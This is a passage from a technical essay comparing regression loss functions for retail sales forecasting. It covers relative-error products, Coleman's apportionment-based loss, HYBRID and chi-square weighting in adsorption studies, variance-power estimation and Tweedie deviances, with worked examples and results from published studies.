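| Log noise uniform between −2 and 2 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.140 |
| Uniform between 0.5 and about 1.6 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.037 |

The product clearly outperforms squared log errors only when the log noise is uniform. No observation can then be off by more than a factor of 7.4, and those near this limit are the most informative about the true value, so giving large errors more weight helps. With the other uniform noise, the product does slightly better than squared logs and much better than the other two. It does worst of the four with the noise that is ideal for the sum, and worse than squared logs when the noise is lognormal.

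Even with the noise that suits the product best, its lead over squared logs is small. Wang, Chen and Chen (2017) explain in *H-relative error estimation approach for multiplicative regression model with random effect* that this noise looks almost normal on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so least squares on logs is already close to ideal. In their own simulations, which gave each group of observations a separate random level, the product was again more precise with log-uniform noise and about equally precise otherwise.

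For lognormal noise, the variance formula that Chen and colleagues derive implies that the large-sample variance of the product's estimates is proportional to sinh(σ²), compared with σ² for least squares on logs. The two variances are within about 1 per cent of each other at σ = 0.5, but the product's is 18 per cent larger at σ = 1. At σ = 1.5, a level of scatter that slow sellers often reach or exceed, it is about twice as large, so the product would need about twice as many observations for the same precision.

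Chen and colleagues also predicted the body fat of men from 12 variables such as age and waist size. They removed one man whose recorded body fat was zero, fitted the models to 200 men and predicted the other 51. The median absolute error was 3.68 percentage points with the product, 3.86 with squared logs, 3.93 with absolute logs and 3.96 with the sum.

The product came first on all four accuracy measures in this test, but only two of them are distinct. The median squared error is the square of the median absolute error, and the other two measures both increase with the size of the log error. A lead of 5 per cent on a single group of 51 men could easily be due to chance. Body fat percentages also vary far less than sales.

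Ming, Yang and Xia (2025), in *L0-regularized high-dimensional sparse multiplicative models*, simulated 200 observations with 2,000 possible predictors, of which only ten mattered, and had the procedure choose the predictors. With log-uniform noise, the average error in the coefficients fell from 0.54 with squared logs to 0.38 with the product. With lognormal noise, it fell from 0.39 to 0.35, although the product did slightly worse in a few of their other lognormal experiments. The product also took about six times as long to compute.

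They then predicted a supermarket's daily number of customers from the sales of 6,398 products, using 464 days of records. Fitting with the product of the two relative errors reduced the average squared log error on new days by about 4 per cent compared with fitting with squared logs. However, the customer numbers had been standardised to a mean of zero, and the researchers exponentiated them to make them positive. A log error here is therefore a difference in standardised customer numbers, so a retailer can learn little about percentage errors from this result.

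Chen and colleagues suggest that the product of the two relative errors could become the standard relative criterion, as least squares is the standard absolute one. Its advantage over one-sided percentage errors is clear from the theory, but its advantage over least squares on logs is usually small and depends on the noise having few extreme values.

### Is the product robust?

Chen and colleagues also expect the product to be more robust in practice than similar criteria. They worked out which noise distribution best suits each criterion in their class, and the one for the product had the heaviest tails among those they compared. A criterion suited to heavy tails should cope better with outliers.

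But the comparison covers only other combinations of A and F. Far from the centre, the product's ideal noise has about four times the density of the sum's, although both densities fall at the same very fast rate. Lognormal noise has much heavier tails than either, so by the same reasoning, least squares on logs is more robust than the product, and absolute log errors are more robust still.

An ordinary stock shortage can carry more weight under the product loss than under squared log error. Suppose a model rightly expects an item to sell 50 units, but the shop runs out after selling one. The product loss for this item is 48, as much as for 96 items combined whose forecasts are off by a factor of two. Under squared log error, it would count as much as 32 such items.

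In simulations, Hirose and Masuda found the product of the two relative errors less robust to outliers than expected. They generated 10,000 data sets of 200 observations each and replaced up to 20 per cent of the values with outliers, either very large (around 150) or very close to zero (around 0.007). The coefficient estimates and the predictions both got worse as the share of outliers grew.

Their remedy gives less weight to observations that are very unlikely under the fitted model. The parameter γ controls how strongly it does this, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary product fit. With γ = 0.5, the estimates were generally better than those from the ordinary fit when the data contained outliers. With γ = 10, they were extremely poor, because the method treated most observations as outliers. The remedy also means that a single minimum is no longer guaranteed, so the algorithm may stop at a solution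 that is not the best.

They also forecast one household's electricity use a day ahead, choosing a household with some readings close to zero. Each forecast used consumption at the same time of day over the previous five days, and they fitted the model to the last 100 days. The ordinary product fit produced several absurdly high forecasts because the readings near zero had distorted the coefficients. With γ = 0.03, these forecasts disappeared. A retailer with many slow sellers or frequent stock shortages could have the same problem. If any actual value is exactly zero, neither the product nor its robust version works.

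### Why small and large items still count equally

Both factors in the product are relative errors, so it is not a compromise between absolute and relative accuracy. In terms of r, the error relative to the actual, the product is r² / (1 + r). This formula depends on actual sales only through r, so g(y) = 1, as for the other relative criteria.

Ming and colleagues consider it an advantage that observations can be in different units of measurement. An analyst could record one product in single items and another in boxes of 100 without changing the loss from either. But this also means that a product's sales volume cannot affect its influence on the fit, and sales volume is essential information if the aim is an accurate total.

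For the four items, for example, the product and the sum both overestimate total sales by about half, as squared log errors do. Both give a b between those of the two one-sided relative criteria, and neither moves it towards the 0.802 that squared error gives.

To give large items more influence, the analyst has to add a weight or include the absolute error in the loss. Weighting each item's product loss by last year's sales gives b = 0.822, and weighting it by the square root of last year's sales gives b = 0.898.

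## Multiplying absolute by relative error at each observation

If one of the two relative errors in the product is replaced by the error in units, sales volume counts again. The loss for each observation becomes

|y − f| × |y − f| / y = (y − f)² / y

The pointwise product multiplies the absolute and relative errors at each observation, then sums the results. This is weighted least squares with weight 1/y. The exponent of y in this weight is −1, halfway between 0 for squared error (weight 1) and −2 for squared percentage error (weight 1/y²).

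### Halfway in the exponent

The product equals r²y, where r is the error relative to the actual value, so g(y) = y. If a model misses an item that sells 10 and an item that sells 10,000 by the same percentage, the higher-selling item counts 1,000 times as much, but if it misses both by one unit, the lower-selling item counts 1,000 times as much. Misses count equally when they are proportional to the square root of sales, so a miss of 3 units on the lower-selling item (30 per cent) adds about the same amount to the loss as a miss of 95 units on the higher-selling one (just under 1 per cent).

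Absolute error also has g(y) = y, but it counts a one-unit miss equally for both items.

For the four items, the growth factor is

b = Σx / Σ(x²/y) = 11,110 / 13,572 = 0.819

This is much closer to the 0.802 of least squares than to the 1.049 of percentage regression. The largest item still has 92 per cent of the weight, and the forecast for the smallest, which sold 20 units, is still 8.

The compromise is easier to see if the model has an intercept:

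| Item (last year's sales) | Actual | Least squares | Product, f = 21.1 + 0.813x | Percentage regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 101 | 29 | 21 |
| 100 | 150 | 172 | 102 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 885 | 834 | 954 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,011 | 8,154 | 9,433 |

With the product criterion, the forecast for the smallest item is 9 units too high instead of 81, and the forecast for the largest is 2 per cent too high instead of 18. But it fits the two items in between worse than either of the other criteria does.

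### Coleman's two exponents

Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, treats this product as one case of a more general loss. He began the work at the US Census Bureau, which estimates population and income for areas of very different sizes. In the letters used here, his loss is

|f − y|^p × y^q, with p > 0 and q < 0

He points out that it equals a weighted product of the absolute and the relative error, with the weights as exponents:

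|f − y|^(p+q) × (|f − y| / y)^(−q)

With p = 2 and q = −1, both exponents are 1, which gives (y − f)² / y.

Coleman derives the loss from assumptions about what a user of the predictions wants. He assumes that a forecast 50 units too high is as bad as one 50 units too low, though he admits that this is not always true. For example, William Tell suffers a much worse loss if he shoots an inch below the apple than if he shoots an inch above it. Coleman also assumes that a larger miss is always worse than a smaller one.

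According to the text of Assumption 3, the loss from a given miss in units should fall as the actual value grows, because a miss of 500 is 50 per cent of 1,000 but only 0.05 per cent of 1,000,000. The printed inequality has the opposite sign, which must be a misprint, since q < 0 makes the loss fall.

Finally, Coleman wants a given percentage error to cost more for a large area than for a small one, which requires p + q > 0. In terms of r, the loss is |r|^p × y^(p+q), so g(y) = y^(p+q), and the condition simply means that g rises with y. Assumption 3 therefore rules out the purely absolute criteria, and p + q > 0 rules out the purely relative ones:

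| p | q | Loss | g(y) | Meets Coleman's conditions? | b for the four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Squared error | y² | No | 0.802 |
| 2 | −1 | Pointwise product | y | Yes | 0.819 |
| 2 | −2 | Squared percentage error | 1 | No | 1.049 |
| 1 | 0 | Absolute error | y | No | 0.800 |
| 1 | −½ | Absolute error divided by √y | √y | Yes | 0.800 |
| 1 | −1 | Absolute percentage error (MAPE) | 1 | No | 1.000 |

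Coleman reports that someone apparently proposed p = 1 and q = −½ for evaluating the Census Bureau's poverty estimates for small areas. These values don't change the result for the four items, because the largest item still has 73 per cent of the weight and so determines the weighted median. With p = 2, q would have to be about −1.75 to give a growth factor midway between 0.802 and 1.049.

### Six areas, ranked in opposite orders

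Coleman compares MAPE with the p = 2, q = −1 loss on six imaginary areas. In scenario 1, every prediction is off by 2 per cent. Scenario 2 halves the error in every area except the smallest, where it rises to 10 per cent. Scenario 3 is slightly better than scenario 1 in four areas, no different in the smallest and worse in the largest.

| Actual value | Scenario 1: error | Loss | Scenario 2: error | Loss | Scenario 3: error | Loss |
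|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 40.00 | 1% | 10.0 | 3% | 90.00 |
| 50,000 | 2% | 20.00 | 1% | 5.0 | 1.7% | 14.45 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 4.00 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.7% | 2.89 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 2.00 | 1% | 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.40 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.04 | 10% | 1.0 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Average | 2% | 11.1 | 2.5% | 2.9 | 1.97% | 18.2 |

MAPE ranks scenario 3 best and scenario 2 worst, but the product ranks them the other way round. In scenario 2, 8 extra people in an area of 100 raise the MAPE, even though the errors in the other five areas shrink by a total of 1,660 people.

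The example is a good argument against MAPE, but it gives no reason to prefer the product to total absolute error, which ranks the scenarios in the same order. The two disagree when the model fits a small area very badly. Starting from scenario 1, suppose the error in the largest area falls from 2,000 to 1,900 and the error in the smallest rises from 2 to 60. Total absolute error falls by 42, and squared error also falls. The product loss falls from 40 to 36.1 in the largest area but rises from 0.04 to 36 in the smallest, so the total product loss rises, as does MAPE.

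### The link to sharing out seats

Coleman's main argument for p = 2 and q = −1 comes from the theory of apportionment, which studies how to divide a whole number of seats among states or parties. Exact shares are almost never whole numbers. Webster's method, known in Europe as Sainte-Laguë, divides every population by the same number and rounds to the nearest whole seat, adjusting the divisor until the seats add up to the required total. The result minimises Σ (s − e)² / e, where s is a state's number of seats and e its exact share. This is the pointwise product, with the seats as the forecast and the exact share as the actual value.

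Coleman cites work by Michel Balinski and Peyton Young showing that Webster's method satisfies many criteria of fairness. One is the absence of size bias, meaning that the method is as likely to favour a group of large states as a group of small ones. He concludes that the method's loss is the natural measure of accuracy when predictions serve as allocations, for instance when a state shares tax revenue among towns by estimated population. A retailer that divides a fixed stock among its shops in proportion to their forecasts is in a similar position. The argument is weaker for forecasts that are not used to allocate anything.

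Hill's method, which apportions the US House of Representatives, has almost the same loss as Webster's but divides by the number of seats, s, instead of the exact share. Suppose two states share ten seats and their exact shares are 1.45 and 8.55. Webster's method gives them 1 and 9 seats, with a loss of 0.163, compared with 0.244 for 2 and 8. Hill's method gives them 2 and 8, with a loss of 0.189, compared with 0.225 for 1 and 9, so the small state gains a seat. Coleman excludes Hill's method for violating Assumption 3, but it violates the symmetry assumption instead. If the actual value is 100, dividing by the forecast makes the loss three times as large for a forecast of 50 as for a forecast of 150, although both miss by 50.

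### Asking the decision-maker for the exponents

When predictions are not allocations, Coleman suggests estimating p and q from the preferences of an impartial decision-maker. The analyst presents pairs of a miss and an actual value, and the decision-maker rates each from 0 per cent (completely unacceptable) to 100 per cent (completely accurate). The loss is 100 minus the rating. The analyst then fits

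log(loss) = constant + p × log(miss) + q × log(actual)

by linear regression.

Suppose a sales manager rates a miss of 10 units on sales of 100 as 95 per cent acceptable and a miss of 20 units on the same sales as 80 per cent acceptable. Doubling the miss raises the loss from 5 to 20, so p = 2. If the manager also rates a miss of 20 units on sales of 400 as 95 per cent acceptable, quadrupling sales cuts the loss from 20 to 5, so q = −1. Real answers will be less consistent, so Coleman uses a regression on many pairs.

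The analyst removes pairs with a rating of zero, because a larger miss could not get a lower rating. A rating of 100 per cent gives a loss of zero, which has no logarithm, so the analyst has to drop that pair or replace the zero with a small number. If the estimates give p + q ≤ 0, either the formula is wrong for this person or the person doesn't want large items to count more.

Coleman warns that a forecaster can easily choose the exponents to make their forecasts look better than a competitor's, and that a decision-maker who cares about one size range can worsen the results for the others. In his example, setting p = 1 and q = −0.95 ranks the three scenarios in the same order as MAPE does. Changing q to −0.85 reverses the ranking, and few people could say which of those two values describes their preferences. Fixing the exponents before anyone has seen the forecasts is therefore safer.

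### The same compromise in the laboratory

Scientists who fit curves to measurements use the same weights. The guide to GraphPad's curve-fitting program Prism describes weighting by 1/Y as a compromise between minimising the squared distance and minimising the squared relative distance. Y here is the height of the fitted curve, not the measured value. Prism can divide the squared residuals by any power K of Y. K = 0 gives ordinary least squares, K = 1 the compromise and K = 2 relative weighting. The guide also explains how to estimate K from the scatter of repeated measurements. Prism leaves out the weights in the first round of fitting because a bad starting curve may be far from the data or even touch zero.

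Chemists came to the compromise through adsorption isotherms. These are curves that describe how much of a substance a solid such as activated carbon holds at each concentration or pressure. The amounts are small at low concentrations, so least squares tends to fit that end of the curve badly. *Composite nanofiber formation using a mixture of cellulose acetate and activated carbon* credits Porter, McKay and Choy, who studied mixtures of dyes in 1999, with the hybrid fractional error function, or HYBRID, and explains that it balances absolute deviation against fractional error. Serafin and Dziejarski (2023), in *Application of isotherms models and error functions in activated carbon CO2 sorption*, define it as

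HYBRID = 100 / (N − P) × Σ (y − f)² / y

where N is the number of measurements and P the number of parameters. They give the same motive, to improve on least squares at low pressure. The factor in front helps in comparing models with different numbers of parameters but has no effect on the fit of any one model.

Anyone copying the formula should check that it includes the square. *Composite nanofiber formation* and *Linearised and non-linearised isotherm models optimization analysis by error functions* both omit it, although the latter's text describes dividing squared errors. If absolute errors replace the squared errors, HYBRID becomes a multiple of MAPE and gives 1.000 for the four items instead of 0.819.

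Serafin and Dziejarski measured how much carbon dioxide is held by activated carbon made from pomegranate peel. The table shows their results at 0 °C for the Langmuir model, a standard isotherm with two parameters, including the maximum capacity.

| Criterion minimised | Fitted capacity (mmol/g) | Average error relative to the measured value | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7.79 | 15.5% | 0.36 |
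| HYBRID | 6.97 | 9.4% | 0.68 |
| Squared error relative to the measured value | 6.16 | 6.1% | 1.99 |

HYBRID gives up some accuracy on each measure but avoids the worst result on both. The choice of criterion matters here partly because the Langmuir curve does not quite match the data. The Radke–Prausnitz model, which has a third parameter, fits much better, and all three criteria give a capacity between 6.99 and 7.07. The Toth model also fits closely, but its capacity ranges from 11.1 to 18.6 depending on the criterion, probably because it is extrapolated far beyond the highest measured value, 5.53.

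Because the true parameters behind real measurements are unknown, *A New Approach in Regression Analysis for Modeling Adsorption Isotherms* (Marković, Lekić and colleagues, 2014) tested fitting methods on simulated data, with 2,000 data sets for each combination of five known isotherms and eleven noise patterns. When the noise was constant, least squares was the best of the practical methods and squared relative error was among the worst. When the noise grew with concentration, least squares generally did worst, and squared relative error came second to a method that also allows for errors in the concentrations. HYBRID ranked between least squares and squared relative error in both cases. The noise patterns apparently did not include the one that suits HYBRID best, in which the standard deviation grows with the square root of the value. On this evidence, HYBRID is a reasonable compromise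 when nothing is known about the noise, but if the noise pattern is known, the criterion that matches it is a better choice.

*Analysis of the Differences Resulting from the Determination of Langmuir Isotherm Coefficients* notes that HYBRID can become very large when a measured value is very small. In sales data, a stock shortage has this effect. If an item runs out after one sale when the forecast was 50, its loss is 49² / 1 = 2,401. An item that sells 10,000 and has a forecast 10 per cent too high adds only 1,000² / 10,000 = 100. The stock shortage therefore adds 24 times as much to the total loss as a 1,000-unit error on a best seller, even though this loss is supposed to favour best sellers. Dividing by the forecast of 50 instead of the one recorded sale would reduce the 2,401 to 48.

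### Dividing by the actual or by the forecast

Dividing by the actual value and dividing by the forecast are both common, sometimes under the same name. Serafin and Dziejarski also list a "chi-square" error that divides by the measured value. It is HYBRID without the constant, and the two give the same Langmuir parameters. *Concurrent photocatalytic degradation of organic pollutants* uses a chi-square that divides by the calculated value. Physicists call the version that divides by the actual value Neyman's chi-square and the one that divides by the forecast Pearson's.

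If sales are uncertain, dividing the squared error by the actual and dividing it by the forecast give very different optimal point forecasts. Dividing by the actual weights each outcome by 1/y, so the optimal forecast is the mean of the reweighted distribution, which is the harmonic mean, 1 / E[1/Y]. Dividing by the forecast gives an expected loss of E[Y²]/f − 2E[Y] + f, which is lowest when f is the root mean square, √E[Y²]. With a weight fixed in advance, such as one divided by last year's sales, the optimal forecast is still the mean.

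| Squared residual divided by | Optimal point forecast | Lognormal sales, median 100, σ = 1 | b for the four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| the actual, y | harmonic mean | 61 | 0.819 |
| last year's sales, x | mean | 165 | 0.825 |
| the forecast, f | root mean square | 272 | 0.831 |

The growth factors are similar only because one item has nearly all the weight. For a product with very erratic sales, one forecast is more than four times the other.

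Dividing by the forecast also makes zero sales easier to handle. If nothing sells, the loss is f² / f = f, so the loss for a forecast of 1,000 is 1,000 times the loss for a forecast of 1. Dividing by actual sales would be impossible in this case. But the upward bias is large for slow sellers. If a product's weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.5, the forecast that minimizes the expected loss is 0.87, which is 73 per cent too high.

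If a model has a free scale factor, such as b, the minimised loss determines the exact error in the total forecast. With the actual in the denominator, the loss is Σ (y − 2f + f²/y). At the minimum, raising or lowering all forecasts by a small percentage cannot reduce the loss, so Σ f²/y = Σ f, and the loss simplifies to Σy − Σf. The total forecast is too low by this amount, which for the four items is 75 units out of 9,170. With the forecast in the denominator, by the same argument, the total is too high by 58 units, half the minimised loss.

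Under Poisson noise the variance equals the mean, so each item adds about 1 to the loss. The forecasts should then be about one unit too low per item in the first case and half a unit too high in the second. Csanád, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of χ² Variants for Poisson-Distributed Data and Ratios*, found exactly this when they fitted a constant to 400,000 simulated counts:

| True average count | Divided by the actual | Divided by the forecast | Poisson likelihood |
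|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.99 | 100.50 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 198.99 | 200.50 | 200.00 |
| 400 | 399.00 | 400.50 | 400.00 |

The shortfall arises because low counts get larger weights, as in percentage regression, and more data does not reduce it. At an average of 100, the shortfall was about 60 times the statistical uncertainty of the fit. A retailer with 100,000 products that each sell about 20 units would forecast roughly 100,000 units too few, or 5 per cent of the total. Sales usually vary more than Poisson counts. If their variance is five times the mean, the shortfall is about five units per product.

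Ji, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Neyman–Pearson Chi-square*, describe two remedies. The first is to fit repeatedly, each time fixing the weights at one divided by the previous round's forecasts. For the four items, a single round gives a growth factor of 0.825, and the total forecast equals actual sales. The second, which they propose themselves, is to add one third of the loss that divides by the actual to two thirds of the loss that divides by the forecast. This reduces the bias because the two losses have biases of opposite sign, one about twice the other. In 10 million simulated sets of ten counts with a true average of 15, the combined loss had about a tenth of the bias of either loss alone. Its optimal point forecast is the cube root of E[Y²] / E[1/Y]. For lognormal sales this is exactly the mean, whatever the scatter, so the loss that divides by the actual, with a target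 of 61, and the loss that divides by the forecast, with a target of 272, combine to give a target of 165. For the four items, the combined loss gives a growth factor of 0.827.

The combination still fails if any actual value is zero. The Poisson likelihood in the last column of the table does not. Maximising it means minimising

Σ (f − y + y × log(y/f))

where the logarithmic term counts as zero if nothing sold. In terms of r, each observation adds y × (r − log(1 + r)), so g(y) = y, just as for the pointwise product, but the optimal point forecast is the mean. Csanád and colleagues recommend likelihood fits for this reason, and it is the same loss that Santos Silva and Tenreyro's Poisson regression minimises. For f = bx, it gives total sales this year divided by total sales last year, 0.825.

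## Setting the weights from the noise

Maximising the Poisson likelihood amounts to assuming that the variance of an item's sales equals their mean. Other assumptions about the noise lead to other weights, because the best weight for an observation is one divided by its variance. Forecasters seldom know these variances, but a simple law often describes them well enough:

variance of sales = φ × (mean sales)^k

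The exponent k is the variance power. The factor φ sets the overall scatter. It multiplies every variance equally, so it doesn't affect the fit. Because the forecast f is the model's estimate of the mean, each squared residual gets the weight 1/f^k.

If an item with mean sales of 100 has a standard deviation of 20 units, the variance power determines the standard deviation of an item with mean sales of 10,000.

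| k | Standard deviation at mean sales of 10,000 | Weight | Kind of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 units (0.2%) | 1 | ordinary least squares |
| 1 | 200 units (2%) | 1/f | Poisson-type weighting, the compromise between squared and squared relative error |
| 1.5 | 632 units (6.3%) | 1/f^1.5 | between Poisson-type and relative weighting |
| 2 | 2,000 units (20%) | 1/f² | relative weighting, for constant percentage scatter |

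### A dial from large items to small ones

For the model f = bx, the weight 1/f^k is proportional to 1/x^k, because b is the same for every item. Weighted least squares then gives

b = Σ x^(2−k) (y/x) / Σ x^(2−k)

This is an average of the four growth factors, with weights x^(2−k).

| k | Share of item 10 | Item 100 | Item 1,000 | Item 10,000 | b | Total forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 0.802 | 8,911 |
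| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% | 0.825 | 9,170 |
| 1.5 | 2% | 7% | 22% | 69% | 0.918 | 10,202 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.325 | 14,721 |
| 3 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.945 | 21,608 |

Increasing k smoothly shifts influence from the largest item to the smallest. Raising k from 0 to 1 increases b by only 0.023, while raising it from 1 to 2 increases b by 0.5, so an analyst whose data span this wide a range needs a fairly good estimate of k.

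### Estimating the variance power

Taking logarithms of the variance law gives log variance = log φ + k × log mean, so the variance power k is the slope of a straight line. GraphPad's guide to Prism recommends collecting at least a dozen repeated measurements at many points along the curve, plotting the log of their variance against the log of their mean, and fitting a line by a method that resists outliers. If one product averages 20 units a week with a variance of 60, and another averages 2,000 with a variance of 60,000, the second product's mean is 100 times the first's and its variance is 1,000 times the first's, so k = log 1,000 / log 100 = 1.5.

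Retailers can't repeat a week, and past weeks are poor substitutes if sales have a trend or a seasonal pattern. Trend and seasonal changes add to the variance, and since they are usually proportional to sales, they push the slope towards 2.

Using the residuals of a fitted model avoids much of this problem. Health economists do this with medical costs, where a few patients cost far more than the rest. Manning, Basu and Mullahy (2003), in *Generalized Modeling Approaches to Risk Adjustment of Skewed Outcomes Data*, recommend a modified Park test. Harvard IQSS's *Choosing variances in general linear models* sets out the steps. The analyst fits a tentative model, often with k = 2, squares its residuals in the original units, here dollars, and then estimates k by fitting the expected squared residual as a constant times f^k.

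Another version, in *Estimating Costs Associated with Disease Model States Using Generalized Linear Models*, relates the log of each squared residual to the log of the forecast. It is easier to compute, but a forecast that happens to be almost exactly right can distort it. A residual of 0.01 units gives a log squared residual of −9.2, and the log is undefined when the residual is zero.

Including zeros can change the estimate of k. In the data that Harvard IQSS describes, fewer than a tenth of people used mental health services in a given year, and the test gave k = 2 for the whole sample but about 2.6 for users only. For the four items, using 2.6 instead of 2 would raise b from 1.325 to 1.844. Sometimes two powers fit almost equally well. In *Time-adjusted direct medical costs of moderate-to-severe chronic graft-versus-host disease*, the Park test pointed to k = 2, but a model with k = 3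 scored slightly better on an information criterion. The researchers kept k = 2 because they found it easier to interpret.

The value of k can also depend on the period over which sales are totalled. For rainfall, *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (Hunt, 2025) reports estimates of 1.18 for five-minute totals at one gauge, 1.57 to 1.85 for daily totals and near 2 for monthly totals. A k estimated from daily sales in single shops may therefore not hold for monthly sales in a region.

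A single k may not hold across one catalogue. If customers buy independently and each item's demand also swings by about 20 per cent, the variance is the mean plus 0.04 times the mean squared. The negative binomial distribution has a variance of this form. The slope is about 1.07 for an item that sells 2 units and almost exactly 2 for one that sells 10,000. With last year's sales as the means, the corresponding weights give b = 1.16 for the four items. The two largest items get about a third of the weight each, the item of 100 gets 26 per cent and the smallest gets 9 per cent, because chance makes its growth factor less reliable.

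A more basic weakness of the Park test is that it can more or less return the k the analyst assumed. On the four items, the version with log squared residuals gives k = 0.2 if the tentative fit used k = 0, 0.9 if it used k = 1, and 2.0 if it used k = 2. The residuals here come largely from forcing one growth factor on items that grew at different rates, and the tentative k determines which items the model fits badly. The test measures noise only if the model's forecasts are about right at every level of sales.

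### Why the weights should use predicted values

Once k is known, the law gives a variance for each item. GraphPad advises against using the variance of the item's own sales record instead, because standard deviations from small samples vary a lot by chance. A product that happens to sell 4 units in each of three weeks would have a variance of zero and an infinite weight. Dividing by actual sales also makes the weights depend on chance, which caused the shortfalls with simulated Poisson counts.

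Predicted values avoid this bias if the analyst holds the weights fixed within each round of fitting, as in the first remedy that Ji and colleagues describe. Once further rounds change nothing, the fit satisfies

Σ (y − f) / f^k × (change in f per unit of the parameter) = 0

A class of losses called deviances leads to the same equation in a single minimisation.

### Poisson, gamma and Tweedie deviances

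Hunt derives the deviance of a single observation as an integral, which for the power law is

d(y, f) = 2 ∫ (y − t) / t^k dt, from t = f to t = y

This is squared error for k = 0, the Poisson deviance (twice the Poisson loss) for k = 1, and the gamma deviance for k = 2. The whole family is called Tweedie, but forecasters usually use the name only for powers between 1 and 2.

| k | Name | Deviance | g(y) | Sales of zero |
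|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error | (y − f)² | y² | allowed |
| 1 | Poisson | 2 (y log(y/f) − y + f) | y | allowed |
| between 1 and 2 | Tweedie | 2 (y^(2−k) / ((1−k)(2−k)) − y f^(1−k) / (1−k) + f^(2−k) / (2−k)) | y^(2−k) | allowed |
| 2 | Gamma | 2 (y/f − 1 − log(y/f)) | 1 | not allowed |

Raising f by a small amount changes the deviance at the rate −2(y − f) / f^k. Averaged over all possible outcomes, this rate is −2(E[Y] − f) / f^k, which is zero only when f equals the mean. The power in the denominator makes the loss steeper or flatter but does not move its lowest point. Every deviance in the table therefore rewards the mean, whatever the actual noise. Squared residuals divided by y^k or by a freely varying f^k do not. For lognormal sales with a median of 100 and σ = 1, the optimal point forecasts are:

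| k | Squared residual divided by y^k | Squared residual divided by f^k | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| 1 | 61 | 272 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 37 | 334 | 165 |
| 2 | 22 | 448 | 165 |

Fissler and colleagues give another reason to choose from this family. Changing the unit of sales, say from single items to boxes of 100, multiplies each of these losses by a constant, so the ranking of models stays the same. Up to a constant factor, the Tweedie deviances are essentially the only losses with this property that are strictly consistent for the mean. An analyst who wants to estimate the mean with a fit that doesn't depend on the unit therefore mainly has to choose k.

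For powers between 1 and 2, the Tweedie distribution describes sales as the total of a random number of orders, each of random size. The number of orders follows a Poisson distribution, and their sizes follow a gamma distribution, which is skewed and always positive. Higher mean sales come partly from more orders and partly from larger ones. With k = 1.5 and φ = 2, an item with mean sales of 1 averages one order of one unit per period, and an item with mean sales of 100 averages ten orders of ten units each. The small item has no orders in 37 per cent of periods, while the large one almost always has some.

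If an item sells nothing, the deviance for k = 1.5 is 4√f. Forecasting 100 units then adds only ten times as much to the loss as forecasting 1, compared with 100 times under the Poisson deviance and 10,000 times under squared error. A retailer worried about stock that never sells may find this too lenient.

Software usually omits the part of the deviance that contains only y and k. CatBoost's *Regression*, a documentation page for a library of tree-based models, defines the Tweedie loss this way and requires the user to supply a power between 1 and 2. The omission does not affect a fit with a fixed k, but the resulting losses cannot be used to choose k. If an item sells 100 units and the forecast is exactly 100, the shortened loss is about 701 for k = 1.1, 40 for k = 1.5 and 18 for k = 1.9. An analyst who picked the lowest loss would choose 1.9, although these losses give no information about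 the noise.

### From M5 to pricing

Forecasters have used the Tweedie loss for retail sales. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes a contest to predict unit sales at Walmart. The data comprised 42,840 series at several levels of aggregation, and entrants had to submit forecasts for the 30,490 series at the lowest level, each covering one item in one store. Most of these series contain many zeros. According to *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026), many entries used the Tweedie loss, and the leading ones relied on LightGBM, a library of gradient-boosted trees, which build a forecast from many small decision trees.

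*Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, 2025) cites a commentary that gives the availability of this loss as one reason tree models did so well. That is plausible, but contest entries also differ in their inputs and methods, so we can't tell from the results how much the loss contributed.

Hunt's rainfall experiments changed only the loss. A network that predicts rain half an hour ahead had a mean absolute error about 2 per cent lower in rainy areas with the Tweedie loss than with squared error. When the network reused its own predictions to forecast further ahead, the advantage grew to about 16 per cent by the fourth step. In a separate task, adding local detail to coarse rainfall maps, the Tweedie version caught about 60 per cent of the most extreme values, compared with 50 per cent for squared error. The Tweedie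 loss seems more likely to have helped because it is less sensitive to noise in the heaviest rain. Hunt's explanation, that squared error penalises rare heavy rain too little, is hard to accept because squared error gives large values more weight than any Tweedie loss does.

*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Zalando, a European fashion retailer, that forecasts each article's sales at different discounts and then picks the best discount. On real sales data, choosing a suitable loss improved the forecasts more than anything else the company tried. To test how the loss affects decisions, Zalando then simulated articles with known responses to discounts and trained two tree models that differed only in the loss, one using squared error and the other Tweedie.

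The two models were almost equally accurate. The Tweedie model's price-weighted squared error on unit sales was 1.8 per cent lower than the squared-error model's, but its error on total sales value was slightly higher. Its median estimate of how strongly sales respond to price was 8 per cent too high, while the squared-error model's was 9 per cent too low. The optimiser then chose discounts to maximise long-term profit. The table compares the result each model predicted with the result its discounts achieved, both as a percentage of the result with perfect knowledge of the coming week's sales.

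| Measure | Squared error: promised | Squared error: achieved | Tweedie: promised | Tweedie: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term profit | 100.05% | 99.96% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Revenue after returns and tax | 107.3% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Immediate profit contribution | 115.0% | 93.1% | 94.2% | 91.6% |

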